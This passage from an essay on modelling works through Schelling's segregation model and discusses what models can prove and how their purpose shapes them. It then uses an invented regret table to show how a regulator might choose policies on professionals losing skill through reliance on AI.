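Here is a run on a small grid with six people of type X, six of type O and four empty squares. A person's neighbours are the people in the surrounding squares, including diagonally. A person is content if at least half of their neighbours are their own type. Discontented people take turns moving, in order from left to right and top to bottom. Each moves to the nearest empty square where they would be content, counting steps across and down. If two squares are equally near, they choose the one where a larger share of their neighbours would be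 their own type.

| Row | Start | After move 1 | After move 2 | After move 3 | After move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X O – O | X – O O | X – O O | X – O O | X – O O |
| 2 | X X – O | X X – O | X X O O | X X O O | X X O O |
| 3 | O – X X | O – X X | – – X X | – X – X | X X – – |
| 4 | X – O O | X – O O | X – O O | X – O O | X – O O |

At the start, eight of the 12 people are discontented. The O in the top row has three neighbours, all of them X, and moves one square to the right. This satisfies the O at the end of the second row, which was outnumbered two to one and now has an even mix of neighbours. Next, the O in the third row moves up to join the other Os. Its arrival leaves the first X in the third row more outnumbered, so this X moves left, and the X beside it, now surrounded by Os, follows. Everyone is then content, including four people who were unhappy at the start and never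 moved.

Across the whole group, the share of neighbours who are the same type rises from 37% to 81%. The number of people with no neighbours of the other type rises from one to seven. Nobody wanted this separation, and everyone would have accepted an even mix.

This starting arrangement was chosen to keep the run short, but Schelling got similar results from random ones. In one, 26 of the 70 people he placed along a line were discontented. After two rounds of moves, 81.5% of neighbours were alike, and 30 people had no neighbours of the other type. If the two types had alternated along the line, nearly everybody would have been content without any separation. On a board with 138 people, the share of like neighbours rose from about half to about four-fifths.

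### What the grid proves

Schelling's model shows that mild preferences can produce strong separation, so a sharply divided city need not be full of people who want to live apart. Similarly, a profession's loss of skill doesn't by itself show that anyone wanted it or was careless.

The model doesn't show that mild preferences divided any actual city. Schelling left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and wrote that his subject might, on some grounds, rank third in importance. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a commentary, calls the model extremely beautiful and profound but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation arose in America. Finding out what happened in a city requires evidence about that city, such as its laws, its lenders' records and its residents' reasons for moving.

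Even the claim that mild preferences are enough needs a condition. Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience*, tried 54 versions of the rules for moving:

- In 14 versions, the population tips from mixed to separated once people demand a large enough share of neighbours like themselves, typically between 35% and 50%.
- In 20, it tips in the same way, but separation breaks down again if people demand much more, because almost no square satisfies them.
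- In 10, it never tips. This tends to happen when people look only nearby, and either move without checking that the new place suits them or give up quickly.
- In the other 10, the outcome depends on how far people search.

Mild preferences divide people only if those people can find places that suit them. A modeller would not have discovered this by trying only one set of rules.

Models like this can also serve as a baseline. Wimsatt's *False Models as Means to Truer Theories* describes biologists who drew family trees of imaginary species that split and died out at random. These trees looked much like real ones, so the pattern of the real trees alone was no evidence that natural selection had shaped them, though it didn't rule selection out. A researcher could also simulate a profession in which AI has no effect on skill, but people retire, change jobs and have good and bad days. If real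 test scores fell no further than the simulated ones, the fall would not be evidence that AI was responsible.

### Built for one purpose, used for another

Wimsatt holds that a model's purpose determines whether it is acceptable and how closely it must fit. Someone who builds a model to predict should show that it has repeatedly anticipated data they had not seen. A model built to explain has to reproduce known facts through mechanisms that could plausibly be at work. For example, the anthropologist Stephen Lansing and a colleague simulated how a network of temples in Bali coordinated farmers' use of water. The simulation helped explain why the system worked well, but didn't predict that farmers elsewhere would invent one like it. A model built to illustrate, such as Schelling's, only has to make a possibility clear.

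This is why each of the five senses of capture needs its own check, and why a model needs a new check when people want to reuse it for another purpose. In the Cévennes, in southern France, farmers played a role-playing game, supported by an agent-based model, about pine trees spreading into their pastures. Playing the game convinced a group of them to act, and they asked to use the same model to plan how to manage their land. The model was detailed enough to start a discussion but not to plan with, so the modellers made a new version with a finer map.

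Modellers can easily make this mistake themselves, because after months of working with a simulation they start to see the world in its terms. Edmonds (2010), in *Bootstrapping Knowledge About Social Phenomena Using Simulation Models*, notes that people often model their own idea of a social process rather than anything they have observed. He calls what they learn "personal" rather than "scientific" knowledge. It can improve their intuition, but other people can't reliably build on it. By that standard, the AI Safety Camp team's discovery of its own unexamined assumptions was personal knowledge.

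Edmonds would accept slower progress in return for more reliable results. Each study should use evidence to rule out some explanations, even if only for one narrow setting. A study of lost skill might test whether the loops at AccComp also operate at a second firm, or whether its accountants stopped checking the software for some other reason.

His argument limits Epstein's without refuting it. A manager who plays with an untested model can learn, for example, that a stable headcount may hide a fall in training. But the manager shouldn't cite the model to a regulator as evidence that training is falling.

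### Do people who build models make better decisions?

The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that people misjudge bathtubs. Most of the support comes from cases such as one in Nan Province, northern Thailand, where cattle herders and forest officials were in conflict over land. Researchers developed a simulation with both sides, and the herders asked for changes so they could try out new ways of managing cattle. Some participants had at first refused to meet the herders. By the end, the two sides trusted each other more and had designed a joint experiment on sown pasture.

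That is a real achievement, but no similar group held the same meetings without a model, so the meetings themselves might have been what helped. Helping to build a model can also be a powerful experience, which may leave people more confident in it than the evidence justifies.

Teachers sometimes give students the bathtub problems at the start and end of a modelling course. Without a comparison group, higher scores at the end would show that the students had improved, but not that modelling was the reason. The scores would also show only that students understood accumulation better, not that they made better decisions. The skill may not transfer, as with the algebra students who could build simulations but could not tell when a shop was fullest.

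For a stronger test, researchers would randomly assign managers either to build a model of how their staff use AI or to discuss the subject for the same number of hours. Both groups would then decide how much work to hand over to AI, and a year later the researchers would test how well their staff work without it. Until such trials exist, the claim that modelling improves decisions about structural harms is plausible but largely untested.

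### Choosing without knowing which model is right

Models can help with a decision more directly, even if nobody knows which of them to believe. In exploratory modelling, an analyst runs many combinations of assumptions and looks for the ones that change the conclusion, rather than reporting one forecast from the most likely assumptions. Epstein considers this kind of testing a major advantage of written models, since nobody can vary hundreds of assumptions in their head.

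Helbing warns that even supercomputers usually can't explore every combination of values in a model with many settings. Ten settings with ten possible values each make ten billion combinations. Analysts therefore run a sample, and may miss a small group of combinations that lead to disaster.

Robust decision making uses these runs to choose a policy. The analyst looks for one that does tolerably well across many possible futures, because the best policy for the most likely future may be disastrous in another. The analyst then searches for the conditions in which the chosen policy would fail and tries to improve it.

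For example, suppose a regulator has three models of lost skill. In the graded model, skill declines gradually with no tipping point. In the threshold model, it suddenly collapses. In the self-correcting model, people take tasks back. The regulator can do nothing, require professionals to do some work without AI, or strictly limit the use of AI. The table shows the total loss from each policy under each model, including any loss the policy itself causes, in invented units.

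Each number in brackets is a policy's regret, which is how much worse the policy does than the best available one if that model is right.

| Policy | Graded | Threshold | Self-correcting | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 (2) | 100 (70) | 5 (0) | 70 |
| Mandatory practice without AI | 18 (0) | 30 (0) | 12 (7) | 7 |
| Strict limits on AI | 40 (22) | 40 (10) | 40 (35) | 35 |

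Mandatory practice does better than strict limits in all three models, so the regulator can reject strict limits without deciding which model is right. The choice between mandatory practice and doing nothing is harder, because doing nothing is better if people correct the problem themselves. One common rule is to work out how far each policy could fall short of the best choice, then pick the policy with the smallest maximum shortfall. Under this rule the regulator would pick mandatory practice, which is never more than 7 units worse than the best choice.

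This rule ignores how likely each model is to be right. A regulator who was almost certain that people would correct the problem might prefer to do nothing. But with these numbers, doing nothing has the lower expected loss only if the self-correcting model is more than ten times as likely to be right as the threshold model. The regulator only has to judge whether the odds are above ten to one, which doesn't require a precise probability.

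The regulator can also check how much the choice depends on the invented figures. If mandatory practice cost an extra 10 units in every model, its largest regret would be 17, still the smallest of the three. The extra cost would have to reach 28 before strict limits matched it under this rule, so the regulator doesn't need to settle whether practice costs 5 units more or less.

### When the important mechanism is missing

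All of this fails if every model leaves out the most important factor. Suppose many professionals would rather quit than do routine work by hand, and the people who leave are the most skilled. Mandatory practice might then lead to a loss of 90, compared with 10 for doing nothing and 40 for strict limits.

Adding this fourth model to the table would raise the largest regret for mandatory practice to 80 and make strict limits the safest choice, with a largest regret of 35. Without it, the regulator would choose mandatory practice and believe that the choice was robust. Orzack and Sober's objection therefore applies here too, where a wrong answer would harm people.

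Adding every imaginable mechanism doesn't solve the problem either, because the smallest-regret rule gives a far-fetched model as much influence as a well-supported one, so one invented disaster could rule out any policy. The regulator has to judge which mechanisms are plausible enough to include, and could start by asking accountants how they would react.

The regulator could also start by requiring practice in a few firms and tracking resignations as well as skill. A small trial can expose a mechanism that nobody thought to model, as long as the harm builds slowly enough for the regulator to see the results and change course.
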